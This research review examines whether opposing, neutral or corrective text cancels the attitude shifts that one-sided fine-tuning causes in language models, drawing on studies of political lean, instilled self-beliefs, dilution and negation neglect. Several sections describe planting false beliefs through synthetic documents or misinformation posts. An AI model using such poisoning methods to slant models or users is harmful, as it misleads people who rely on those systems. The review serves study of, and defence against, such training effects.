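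| GPT-4.1, OpinionsQA | −0.039 | +0.025 | −0.013 | 67% | 152% |
| Gemma, judged free text | −0.039 | +0.087 | −0.060 | −54% | 169% |
| Gemma, forced choice | −0.179 | +0.069 | −0.065 | 64% | 194% |

The balanced model is to the right of its starting model in every test, though no single percentage summarises these results.

On OpinionsQA, the model's answers moved closer to those of both parties, by 0.015 for Democrats and 0.028 for Republicans. The partisan score fell because the shift toward Republicans was larger. With balanced answers in the assistant tone, the score was 0.046, almost unchanged from its starting value of 0.047.

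GPT-4.1 also took a forced-choice test, in which the balanced model picked the left-leaning option 60% of the time, compared with 23% for the right-trained model and 84% for the left-trained model. The balanced model's rate varied by topic and was 95% on criminal justice and 49% on cultural taste. A model trained on even-handed answers can therefore still pick the same side nearly every time on some topics when it is forced to choose. The published results don't include a score for the starting model, so they don't show how far the balanced training moved it.

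### Why balanced answers moved the models right

Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics text "still carries right-coded implications" relative to the starting model. For example, an economist who weighs efficiency against equity gives efficiency half the space. The other possible explanation is the unequal pull towards the middle, which would move a left-leaning model to the right even if the text had no lean.

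If right-leaning implications cause the shift, the model should move right wherever it begins, possibly past the middle. If a pull towards the middle causes it, the shift should be largest on the subjects where the model leans most, and it should stop near 0.5.

Most of the free-text results fit the pull towards the middle. On economics questions that were not in the training set, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 before training and 0.50 afterwards. Gemma's results are more informative because they include a starting score for each of twelve subjects. Gemma leaned furthest left on criminal justice, where it started at 0.65 and the balanced set moved it by −0.10. On Chinese politics it started at 0.54 and moved by −0.03, and on physical left and right it started at 0.50 and didn't move. Every subject ended between 0.50 and 0.55. The correlation between the starting lean and the size of the shift is about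 0.95 across all twelve subjects, or about 0.9 without the physical directions. Errors in the starting scores would inflate that correlation somewhat, since those scores are used to calculate both the lean and the shift, but probably not enough to create it.

Another result counts against the idea that the balanced answers have right-leaning implications. The researchers put five training examples into the prompt of the unmodified GPT-4.1 and asked it to continue in the same style and with the same values. Five right-leaning examples moved its economics answers by −0.22, nearly as far as fine-tuning did. Five balanced examples moved them by +0.01. If the balanced examples had mildly right-wing implications for GPT-4.1, they should have moved its answers at least a little to the right.

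The forced-choice test on Gemma is evidence against a pull towards the middle. Gemma started with 38.6% left-leaning choices, so such a pull should have raised the figure, but it fell to 32.1% after training on the balanced set. Right-leaning implications would explain the fall, and so would something that all the economics sets have in common. The right-leaning and left-leaning sets shifted Gemma by −0.179 and +0.069 on this test. Their average, −0.055, estimates the part of the shift that does not depend on the side taken, and it is close to the balanced set's −0.065. On judged free text, however, the same average is +0.024, while the balanced set shifted Gemma by −0.060, so a shared effect can't fully explain that shift.

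Tone may well explain part of the shift after balanced training. Rewriting the balanced answers in an assistant's voice, with the content unchanged, reduced GPT-4.1's average shift from −0.053 to −0.015. The same rewriting reduced the right-leaning shift by only about 37% and the left-leaning shift by about 16%. GPT-4.1 already writes like an assistant, so it had less to learn from text in that voice.

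In a separate part of the study, training Gemma on 100 scientifically accurate answers about food-safety subjects such as bacterial growth moved its judged political answers by −0.032, over half the shift from the balanced economics set. The food-safety answers contain no politics or economics, so the hidden implications of economic theory can't have caused this shift. Training on plain technical answers may make a model drop some of its usual phrasing, which the judge scores as mildly left-wing.

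The rightward shift on free text is therefore probably due mainly to the pull towards the middle and partly to tone. Adding left-leaning arguments to correct the shift would be a mistake for anyone who wants a model in the middle. For someone who wants to preserve the starting model's opinions, the simplest fix suggested by these results is to write the answers in the starting model's voice.

### Balanced training under leading questions

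A model's average lean can be close to zero even if the model has changed in other ways. Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts to probe for far-right views and 85 for far-left views. Many of the prompts are worded to encourage an extreme answer by stating a premise as if everyone shared it. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

On the far-right prompts, the starting model scored 0.09, the right-trained model 0.28 and the balanced model also 0.28. By this measure, replacing right-leaning answers with balanced ones removed none of the increase. On the far-left prompts, the starting model scored 0.11, the left-trained model 0.37 and the balanced model 0.22, so using balanced answers instead of left-leaning ones removed 58% of the increase.

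The researchers reran the far-right prompts with five answers each instead of three. On the same scale, the starting model scored 0.14, the right-trained model 0.40 and the balanced model 0.29. The share of the shift removed was therefore 42%, compared with 0% in the first run, which suggests that all these shares are imprecise. However, the balanced model scored higher than the starting model in both runs.

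The result is very different for the eight neutral prompts, which just ask for the model's opinion of a group or topic. The judge marked 28% of the right-trained model's answers to these as extreme, and none of the balanced model's 160. But the balanced model went along with leading questions more often than the starting model did. A plausible reason is that the starting model often declines or corrects a loaded premise, while every balanced training answer engages with its question as a textbook would. If so, opposing text would not remove this change, because text on both sides would teach the same habit of engaging. An evaluation with only neutral questions would not detect the change.

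### Mixing in another belief about the self

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied beliefs about the self and mixed different beliefs in one training set. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, coping habits, memories and explanations of events. The researchers asked whether training a language model on the immediate thoughts alone would also shift the rest.

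The researchers used six beliefs in three opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 brief first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who held that belief. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs. The researchers then trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

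For the test, clinicians wrote 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice, so there was no generated text to judge. Twelve situations call for an immediate thought, as in training. The main analysis uses 60 others, at five levels that the training questions didn't cover: statements of the core belief, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

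At those untrained levels, choices of the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the chance rate with six options, by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model. They rose at each of the five levels in all ten models. The researchers trained four of the models with three seeds, and the results varied little between seeds. The economics experiment lacks this check.

A general drift towards gloomy or cheerful replies explains only part of this. If training on "incapable" had only made a model more negative in general, the model would have chosen each of the three negative beliefs a third of the time. Across the ten models and six beliefs, the trained belief accounted for 46% to 52% of the choices on its own side, negative or positive. The exception was "unlovable", since training on it raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable", two beliefs that the clinicians also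 often confused when they sorted the replies.

The mixing test used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and only the three negative beliefs ("incapable", "worthless" and "unlovable"). In each run, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training replies expressed the target belief. The rest were either emotionally neutral replies to the same events or replies expressing the other two negative beliefs. With three beliefs, four proportions and three seeds, there were 36 matched pairs of runs.

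Replies from the other beliefs lowered the specificity of the shift by 6.2 points more than neutral replies did. It would be easy to read this as evidence that opposing text works better than neutral text, and that would be wrong for two reasons. First, the opposite of "incapable" is "capable", and the researchers never used "capable" replies as replacements. Text that expresses a different negative belief isn't counter-content. Second, specificity is not the size of the shift. It is:

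specificity = shift towards the target belief − average shift towards the other two negative beliefs

The replacements came from the same beliefs that the formula subtracts. In an invented example, a model trained with neutral replacements moves 20 points towards "incapable" and 5 points towards each of the other two beliefs, so its specificity is 15. With replacements from those two beliefs, it might still move 20 points towards "incapable" but 11.2 points towards each of the others. Specificity would then fall by 6.2 points even though the shift towards "incapable" had not changed. The published difference is compatible with this example. Wu and colleagues conclude that mixing in a second belief weakens the effect, but their result supports that conclusion only for specificity.

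Training three of the models on neutral replies alone raised choices of "worthy" by 13.9 to 24.4 points. These replies took no side on the question, but they may have shifted the models because calm reactions to a late bus sound like those of someone with decent self-esteem. A researcher who assumes that neutral text has no effect would wrongly attribute this shift to the counter-content.

Training a model on one belief also made replies expressing the opposite belief more likely relative to other replies on that opposite side. After training on "incapable", for instance, "capable" replies became more likely relative to "worthy" and "lovable" ones. This held in all ten models. It seems to happen because opposing texts share a topic, since reactions about failing an exam and reactions about passing one both make competence a more likely topic. An equal mixture might return a model to an even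 split between "capable" and "incapable" but still leave it more likely to talk about ability.

The training also affected behaviour. On factual questions that both versions answered correctly when they had to choose an answer, models trained on "incapable" gave 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability to "I don't know" as models trained on "capable". Because this compares two one-sided models, it doesn't show how far either moved from the starting model, or where a model trained on a mix would fall. Both could be measured without new text, because Wu and colleagues already have "capable" and "incapable" reactions to the same few hundred prompts.

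### The form of the opposing text

Counter-content might match the one-sided data in quantity and still have less effect if it comes in a weaker form. Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences to Llama 3.1 8B in four ways and measured the shift at the untrained levels:

| How the training presented the sentences | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies in a conversation | 22.0 |
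| The thoughts of another person, called Sam | 16.5 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 |

Two other models produced the same order, with small differences in the size of the shifts. The worksheet examples still produced about half the shift, so attributing a view to someone else or labelling it as an example weakens its effect but doesn't eliminate it. If a customer balanced 500 first-person replies with 500 worksheet examples of the opposite belief, much of the original shift would probably remain.

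*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports broadly similar results. The study trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting attitude shifts were smaller on questions less related to the training subjects, but they still affected a separate task that measures gender bias. The study also trained models on machine-written documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis (synthetic document fine-tuning). Those documents changed the models' sentiment on direct questions about the subject but had no effect on loosely related questions or on the separate tasks.

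The abstract reports no results for a mixture of liberal and conservative conversations, so the study is evidence about how the effects of one-sided data spread, but not about whether balanced data cancels them. It does suggest that balancing could fail if the opposing data came as documents. Slanted conversations may change a model's behaviour on other tasks while documents do not, in which case adding documents for the other side could correct the answers on the subject itself but leave the behaviour elsewhere unchanged. The conversations and documents covered different subjects, so confirming this difference would require testing both forms on the same subject.

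### Removing slanted text

An older experiment changed the proportion of slanted sentences by deleting some of them. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2023) had models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. They then fine-tuned models from three families, including GPT-2 (a small model from 2019), on Twitter posts by US Republicans or Democrats. The odds that a sentence was negative were 82% higher for "They are" than for "We are" before fine-tuning, and 550% higher afterwards. The odds that a sentence was positive were 86% higher for "We are" than for "They are" before fine-tuning, and 361% higher afterwards.

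The researchers next trained GPT-2 seven times, once on all the partisan posts and six times with only 50% or 0% of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both. Keeping half of either kind lowered both biases only slightly, whereas removing both kinds entirely brought them to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it. If the effect were proportional to the amount of slanted text, removing half would have lowered the biases far more. A small share of slanted text may therefore be enough to produce most of a shift, which would limit any remedy that leaves the slanted text in.

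None of the seven runs added posts by the other party, so they don't test whether opposing posts cancel the effect of one-sided ones. There is also good reason to doubt that such posts would help. Republicans and Democrats disagree about who "they" are, but posts from both parties praise "us" and attack "them", and fine-tuning on partisan posts strengthened both habits. Training on both parties' posts might therefore cancel the opposing policy opinions but still add to the hostility. Hu and colleagues could have checked this by training one more model on equal numbers of posts from each party.

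Of the fine-tuning results described here, only those from Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers come from a balanced set, with one model trained per set. None of the other results comes from an equal mixture of opposing texts.

### Opposing arguments in the prompt

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tests balance more thoroughly, using arguments that a model reads just before it answers. Triedman and Shmatikov collected 107 contested questions, such as gun control and whether golf is a sport, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with arguments that people had written for each side. They asked nine then-current models to pick a side. The prompt contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, a 3-to-1 majority for one side, or equal numbers for both. They worded the questions neutrally. They also randomised the order of the arguments because earlier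 work had found that larger models favour whatever comes last.

One-sided arguments changed the models' stance on many but not all issues. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model already took one side at least 95% of the time with no arguments in the prompt. Sometimes arguments shifted a model's stance in the opposite direction. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favourable to a ban on TikTok when the prompt contained only the case against it.

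A test like this is a poor basis for predicting the effect of balanced training, because arguments in a prompt don't change the model's parameters, so the next conversation starts from the old attitude. Graham and colleagues' prompting test shows how much the effects of prompting and training can differ. Five right-leaning economics examples in the prompt moved GPT-4.1's answers on the ten unrelated subjects by an average of only −0.01, compared with −0.20 after fine-tuning. The gap was smaller for left-leaning examples, which moved the answers by an average of +0.15 in the prompt and +0.19 after fine-tuning.

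Balanced arguments in a prompt can also change whether a model takes a position. Without any arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to pick a side on gun control 83.3% of the time and on legal abortion 37.8% of the time. Triedman and Shmatikov found that including any arguments, even balanced ones, drastically lowered its refusal rate. A score that averages only the answers where a model picks a side would not reflect that change.

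## Experiments that dilute one-sided data with neutral material

Opposing text might shrink an attitude shift only by diluting the one-sided data, which neutral text could also do. Suppose training on essays that support a city's driving charge shifts a model's attitude by 20 points. Adding an equal number of essays against the charge reduces the shift to 4 points, while adding the same number of bread recipes reduces it to 12. The recipes remove 8 points without mentioning the charge, so only the further 8-point reduction from the opposing essays is evidence that their arguments mattered.

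None of the experiments below trained models on both one-sided data mixed with neutral text and one-sided data mixed with opposing text. Wu and colleagues came closest, but they compared neutral replies with replies expressing other negative beliefs, and neither kind opposes the one-sided data. Experiments with neutral text alone still provide a baseline, because opposing text would have to reduce the shift by more than neutral text does before the difference could be credited to its arguments.

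### One partisan answer in fifty

Chen and colleagues ran an early dilution test in 2024, on models now several generations old. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 partisan answers, one subject at a time. To test quantity and dilution, they used only Llama-2-7B, trained it on answers about gender and sexuality, and measured its opinions on three other subjects. The table gives its scores before and after training on the undiluted answers, calculated from the published proportions of left, neutral and right answers. Scores range from −1 (every answer leaned left) to +1 (every answer leaned right).

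| Subject tested | Starting model | After left-leaning answers | After right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | −0.66 | −0.94 | +0.59 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.82 | +0.22 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.95 | +0.33 |

On immigration, where the model began in the middle, 100 left-leaning answers moved it to about −0.7, most of the shift that 1,000 produced. A hundred right-leaning answers moved it a long way on the economy and race but barely on immigration. So 100 examples were enough to cause a large shift in most of these cases.

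Chen and colleagues diluted the 1,000 partisan answers with ordinary ones from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. They added 10,000 of these in one run and the whole set in another, where the partisan answers made up less than 2% of the training data. The shifts survived in both runs, and the researchers describe the effect in the second as substantial. They show the scores for the mixtures only in a chart, without the figures needed to calculate what share of the shifts, if any, the dilution removed.

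The researchers also trained a model on Alpaca alone, and it moved left. They suspect that Alpaca contains some ideological content. This makes the left-trained mixtures hard to interpret. On the economy and race, the starting model was already close to the end of the scale, and Alpaca pushed it in the same direction as the partisan answers. The right-trained mixtures are a better test because Alpaca pushed the model away from the partisan answers.

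The drift also changes how to calculate the share of the shift removed. Suppose, with invented figures for the mixtures, that Alpaca alone takes the economy score from −0.66 to −0.80, and that Alpaca plus the right-leaning answers takes it to 0.00. Measured from the starting model, the shift is 0.66, down from 1.25 without filler, so the filler removed 47%. But compared with the filler alone, the right-leaning answers moved the score by 0.80, so their influence fell by only 36%. The 47% describes where the model ended up, which is what a customer would see, while the 36% measures how far the filler weakened the partisan text.

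The choice of test questions probably explains part of why so much neutral material did so little to reduce the shift. Chen and colleagues drew them from the same machine-written collection as the partisan training examples, and many end with a list of survey options. The model could learn to give partisan answers to questions that look like opinion surveys and ordinary answers to everything else, and thousands of ordinary instructions would do nothing to prevent that. The Political Compass Test might have shown whether the shift after diluted training extended to other kinds of questions, but the researchers report its results only for undiluted training.

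The full collection of right-leaning answers on gender and sexuality was also mixed. GPT-4 labelled 43% of the answers right, 49% neutral and 8% left. Training on answers from this collection still moved the economy score by 1.25 points, which is most of the way across the scale. GPT-4 and the human annotator often disagreed about which answers were neutral, so some of the 49% may have a slant that GPT-4 missed.

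### Equal numbers of economics and general answers

The closest modern counterpart is the mixing test by Graham and colleagues on GPT-4.1. They kept all 200 right-leaning or left-leaning economics answers and added 200 answers to programming, productivity and everyday how-to questions, with no overt political content. The shifts below use their scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative number is a move to the right. The scores from Chen and colleagues run in the opposite direction. The share removed is measured against the shift from training on the same economics answers alone.

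| Subject | Right-leaning + generic | Share removed | Left-leaning + generic | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.00 | 100% | +0.14 | 30% |
| Non-Western politics | −0.05 | 78% | +0.11 | 45% |
| Environment | −0.10 | 60% | +0.14 | 18% |
| Science and technology | −0.04 | 78% | +0.11 | 48% |
| Moral reasoning | −0.01 | 93% | +0.06 | 63% |
| History before 1900 | −0.02 | 90% | +0.10 | 57% |
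| Health | −0.01 | 94% | +0.10 | 57% |
| Education | −0.03 | 86% | +0.11 | 42% |
| Personal relationships | +0.01 | 105% | +0.07 | 53% |
| Cultural taste | +0.01 | 108% | +0.04 | 80% |
| Average | −0.024 | 88% | +0.098 | 49% |

The left-trained model kept about half of its shift, and the confidence interval excludes zero on all ten subjects. The right-trained model kept an eighth of its shift and remained significantly different from the starting model only on the environment and science.

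Adding neutral material to the right-leaning data left GPT-4.1 closer to its starting score than replacing that data with balanced writing did. The model scored −0.024 after training on all 200 right-leaning answers plus 200 non-political ones, and −0.053 after training on balanced academic answers instead. Neutral material also had the larger effect in the five-answer run of the far-right prompts. The starting model scored 0.14, the right-trained model 0.40, and the model trained on the diluted data 0.22. Dilution therefore removed 69% of the increase, compared with 42% for balanced answers.

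Tone may explain some of this, since the filler was written as helpful assistant answers and the balanced set as academic prose. Balanced answers in an assistant's voice left GPT-4.1 at −0.015, slightly closer to where it started than the filler did. For left-leaning data, balanced answers in either voice worked clearly better than filler. These comparisons are between single training runs, and Graham and colleagues call the runs a pilot in their list of computing costs.

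The mixed sets contained equal numbers of generic and economics examples, but the generic answers were longer. By the published token counts, the sets contained roughly 1.4 times as much generic text as economics text, so the generic text may have had more influence than the equal number of examples suggests.

### Why the left-leaning shift survived better

Graham and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left, arguing that filler weakens a shift against this lean more than a shift with it. But without filler, the two shifts were almost equal in size, at −0.203 and +0.194. Their explanation leaves open why the lean would resist a move to the right only after the researchers added programming advice. Perhaps 800 updates on economics alone overwhelmed the lean, while the generic answers in the diluted data reinforced the model's usual way of answering.

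A leftward drift caused by the filler itself would explain the numbers equally well. The table separates the two parts as before, using half the distance between the right-trained and left-trained models and their average:

| | Part that depends on the side | Shared drift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics answers alone | 0.199 | −0.005 |
| Economics and generic answers | 0.061 | +0.037 |

On this reading, the filler removed 69% of the side-dependent part of each model's shift and moved both models 0.04 to the left. This leftward move cancelled most of the remaining right-leaning shift and added to the remaining left-leaning one. The average of the two diluted models is to the left of the starting model on all ten subjects, as expected if the generic answers pushed the models left. Alpaca moved Llama-2-7B in the same direction.

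Deciding between the two explanations would require training GPT-4.1 on the 200 generic answers alone, and Graham and colleagues don't report such a model. A shift of about +0.04 would support the drift explanation, while no shift would support theirs. Without that test, "88% removed" and "49% removed" fairly describe where the two models ended up, but neither is a reliable estimate of how well dilution works.

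They cite the extreme-views prompts as a second example of the asymmetry, because filler hardly changed the left-trained model's score (0.12 without it and 0.11 with it). But they tested the diluted models only on the far-right prompts. The left-trained model scored slightly below the starting model's 0.14 on these prompts even without filler, so there was no increase for the filler to remove. The far-left prompts would test the claim, because left-leaning training did raise the score on those.

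### Filler when the slant is only a style

Sometimes there is no opposing argument to add. In one such case, described in a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from *Evolution*, an essay by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini then labelled almost all the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. GPT-4.1 nevertheless became significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test after training on them. Training on an equal mix of rewritten and original excerpts produced a smaller shift in the same direction.

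Both halves of this mixture make the same claims about natural selection, but they seem to be written by different kinds of people. The likeliest explanation is that the model inferred a persona from the style and adopted some of the opinions that go with it. The Victorian prose probably made that inference less certain without ruling the persona out. Counterarguments would be useless here, because a writing style, such as a way of using capital letters, makes no claim to rebut. A set in an opposite style might work better than the Victorian originals, but the post doesn't test one.

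This is weak evidence for any particular size of effect. The post's author gave each model the test ten times, which doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The test could also produce a false shift in this direction, since a model that always picks the first option scores as authoritarian. But the author quotes written explanations the model gave with its choices, which make it less likely that the result is purely an artefact. A further model trained only on the original excerpts is the control that Graham and colleagues' mixing test lacks.

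### Weaker traces and a weaker belief

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied how filler changes a model internally. The researchers gave the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same random web pages and subtracted one model's internal activity from the other's over the first five tokens. The average difference reflected the training subject even though the web pages were unrelated to it. When the researchers translated the difference into words, 20% to 80% of the top results were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Adding the difference to the model's activity as it wrote made it produce text much like that data. A separate language model with access to these readings could identify the general training subject for 91% of the 33 models in the study.

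Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by favouring baking whatever the context. They tested this by resetting the relevant part of the fine-tuned model's activity to the starting model's values. The reset worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. It improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them, as one would expect if a constant bias towards the training topic was useful only for the training set. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it made predictions of ordinary text slightly worse, but so did similar resets in unrelated directions.

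If that explanation is right, training on unrelated text should reduce the bias, because a model biased towards baking is worse at predicting a page about plumbing. To test this, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach three false claims to three small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They kept the 40,000 synthetic documents fixed and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding only 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably. With 80,000, text generated by adding the difference was only slightly more similar to the training documents than ordinary output was, although some relevant words remained readable in Qwen3 1.7B.

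Adding neutral web texts also weakened the models' belief in the false claims. The effect was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where 4,000 web texts were enough to remove the detectable traces but noticeably weakened the belief. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the belief fell much less than the traces did. Minder and colleagues consider the weaker belief a drawback, because they wanted models that hold the claim firmly without the traces. For someone trying to remove an attitude shift, the weaker belief is the benefit, and these results are discouraging because two of the three models kept most of the belief.

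An auditor who sees the traces disappear can't conclude that the belief has gone too, because the two are distinct. The beliefs here also concern facts, such as the correct oven temperature for a cake, and neutral filler may affect political opinions differently.

### Adding filler and substituting it

Chen et al., Graham et al. and Minder et al. added filler to a fixed number of one-sided texts. Replacing half of the one-sided texts with filler, keeping the total fixed, is a different experiment. A simple model of training shows when the two designs give different results.

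Suppose that training gives a model a general lean of size s, which affects what it writes on every subject. Each one-sided text pushes the lean up by g − hs, a push that weakens as the lean makes such text easier to predict. Each filler text pushes the lean back by ks, because the lean makes ordinary text harder to predict. With n one-sided texts and m filler texts, the lean stops growing when n(g − hs) = mks. Without filler, it stops at g/h. Comparing the two gives:

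share removed = rκ ÷ (1 + rκ), where r = m/n and κ = k/h

The ratio r is the amount of filler per one-sided text, and κ is how strongly one filler text counteracts the lean. After long training, only the ratio matters. After short training, the lean is still close to zero, so the filler has almost no effect, and the result depends on how many one-sided texts the model has read. The table shows both cases for the driving charge, with κ set to 1.

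| Training set | Share removed after a short run | Share removed after a long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essays for the charge and 1,000 recipes | about 0% | 50% |
| 500 essays for the charge and 500 recipes | about 50% | 50% |

A study of counter-content therefore needs a control that uses neutral text, such as recipes, in the same way. If the study adds opposing essays, the control should add neutral text, and if it replaces some of the one-sided essays, the control should replace them with neutral text. In real models, replacement alone may barely reduce the attitude shift, because the effect of one-sided text often levels off early. On immigration, most of Llama-2-7B's shift had occurred after 100 left-leaning answers, so cutting the number of answers from 1,000 to 500 would have reduced it very little.

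Filler also lengthens training. Adding 200 generic answers raised the number of updates to GPT-4.1 from 800 to 1,600. If Chen and colleagues kept their usual settings, adding all of Alpaca raised it from about 190 to about 9,900. The extra updates give the filler more time to reduce a general lean, but also give the model more time to learn which prompts call for partisan answers. Repeating the one-sided text to match the number of updates would not isolate the filler's effect, because the model would also train on the one-sided text more often.

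In the GPT-4.1 experiment, filler removed about 69% of the side-dependent shift at a ratio of one to one, which corresponds to a κ of about 2.3 in the formula. With the same κ, filler would have removed 99% of the shift at Chen and colleagues' ratio of one to fifty, but they found a substantial shift. So the ratio alone is not enough to predict how much filler a training set needs. The two experiments used different models, filler and training subjects, but the difference in test questions may matter most. Graham and colleagues asked about subjects far from economics, where only a general lean would show, while Chen and colleagues used questions that resembled the training examples.

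For the opinion on the trained subject, κ may be close to zero. Every essay about the driving charge still supports it, however many recipes the set contains, so frequency matching predicts that a model trained for long enough will support it too. Only adding essays against the charge would lower the proportion that support it. Filler could then remove most of the spillover onto policing or the environment and leave the model just as one-sided about driving charges. Graham and colleagues kept 25 economics questions out of training and tested their undiluted models on them, but they don't report results for the diluted models.

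## Experiments that correct false claims inside the training data

When an opinion can't be diluted away, a developer might leave the one-sided text in the training set and attach a correction to it. The best tests of this idea use factual claims, such as what the capital of France is, because a researcher can count wrong answers without using a judge model or deciding where the political middle lies. The results may not carry over to attitudes, for two reasons. Models start out assigning nearly all probability to Paris as the capital of France, but few favor one view of a driving charge that strongly. A false claim can also be corrected with a single fact, while people oppose a charge for many different reasons.

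### Warnings attached to a false claim

Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, made up six claims and trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on documents about them. Some documents treated the claims as true. Others also denied them, using a flag that the claim was false, a more specific correction, or a negation inside the sentence that made the claim. The belief rate is how often the model treats the claims as true.

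| Training documents | Belief rate | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.5% | – |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% | 0% |
| Claim flagged as false | 88.6% | 4% |
| Claim with specific corrections | 39.9% | 58% |
| Negation inside the claim's own sentence | near 0% | nearly all |

Flagging the claims as false therefore had almost no effect. The ranking is the same on the log-odds scale, where the flags removed 7% of the shift and the specific corrections removed 47%. In the last row, every mention of a claim is itself negated, so no sentence asserts the claim any more. This is closer to replacing the one-sided text than to correcting it.

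The model can understand the warnings, because it treats the claims as false when the same documents are in its prompt. The problem arises only in training, and the way training works suggests why. The model has to predict every word of a document, and a warning in a separate sentence changes few of those predictions. Hundreds of other words still describe the claim and its supposed details, and each makes the claim a little more probable. In "the charge did not halve traffic", by contrast, the model must predict "not" at the point where the true and false versions diverge.

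*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) offers a related explanation. It found that models tend to learn which words appear together in a text rather than the fact that the text asserts. A model that learned this way would connect the charge with halved traffic whatever the warning said. But co-occurrence can be only part of the explanation, because the same words also appear together in sentences with a negation inside them, and the model learned those sentences correctly.

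Models can learn to discount text that carries a certain marker if other training data contradicts such text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues put random strings of letters in front of definitions that linked made-up names to famous people. Definitions with one string always agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the training data, while definitions with the other string always contradicted them. In later training, the model absorbed new definitions more readily if they carried the reliable string. The effect was small, and the model had still absorbed some of the unreliable definitions despite the contradicting question-and-answer pairs.

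This suggests that a warning might work better if the training set also contained documents that stated the truth, because the warning would then help the model predict those documents. If the set's only statements about a claim are falsehoods with warnings attached, training doesn't encourage the model to use the warnings in this way. Nobody has tested combining warnings with true documents on the claims from *Negation Neglect*.

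Mayne and colleagues also extended their result from claims to behaviour, and found that a model can still learn a bad behaviour from documents that warn against it. This is the closest their work comes to attitudes, because a behaviour, like an attitude, is a pattern in a model's responses rather than a single fact. The finding suggests that training on a slanted essay under the heading "This essay presents only one side" would shift a model's attitudes nearly as far as training on the essay alone.

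### Whether an expert's denial works better

An informal follow-up, posted on a forum, tested different kinds of denial of roughly the same length. A plain statement that the document was false again had little effect. Having a credible expert deny the claim, or attributing the document to a well-known fiction author, lowered the model's belief significantly. The researcher's first explanation was that these framings resemble text in the models' original training data, which rarely includes a bare logical denial of a whole document.

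The experiment used only one claim, and a reader objected that the model might have learned to disbelieve that claim without learning anything general about denials. The researcher agreed and traced the result largely to differences in phrasing. Any mention of the claim's subject (athletics or medals) in the denial made a significant difference, while blanket denials remained unreliable. The expert's apparent advantage therefore probably came from being specific, which fits the gap between flags and specific corrections in *Negation Neglect*.

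Two other studies give little reason to rely on an expert's authority. Slocum and colleagues found that citing famous institutions in support of a false claim barely affected how well a model learned it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information in a prompt. The models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media as sources, but repeating the less credible version reversed that preference. A document that repeats a false claim throughout and quotes an expert once has the same imbalance, though repetition could have a different effect in training than in a prompt.

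### Corrections as the model's own answers

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models from 2023 and 2024 to respond to false claims with corrections. They paired each of 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected with a correction, then mixed the pairs with 30,609 ordinary questions and true answers, so that the pairs made up 5% of the training examples. On 200 false claims outside the training set, the models' average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%.

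Adding more corrections helped less after the first few per cent. Mistral 7B rejected 47.5% of the false claims before training, 64.5% when corrections made up 2% of the training mix, 79.0% at 5% and 85.0% at 20%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.4 to 55.2 at 20%. After training on health claims alone, the model rejected 84.2% of other health claims but only 61.8% of political ones.

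These figures don't show that the models became better at telling true from false. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that called every claim false would score 100%. The 12.4-point rise on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study also didn't train a model on the ordinary questions alone, which would have shown how much the 30,609 true answers contributed. And because Raza and colleagues never trained the models on the false claims first, there was no shift from one-sided data for the corrections to remove. The experiment does show that corrections can teach a model a general habit when they are the responses it learns to give, at least when the false claim is in the question.

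### Rewriting the false posts

During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral background text. Each version of the training used three random seeds and the same amount of text. Where included, the false posts made up less than 2% of the text.

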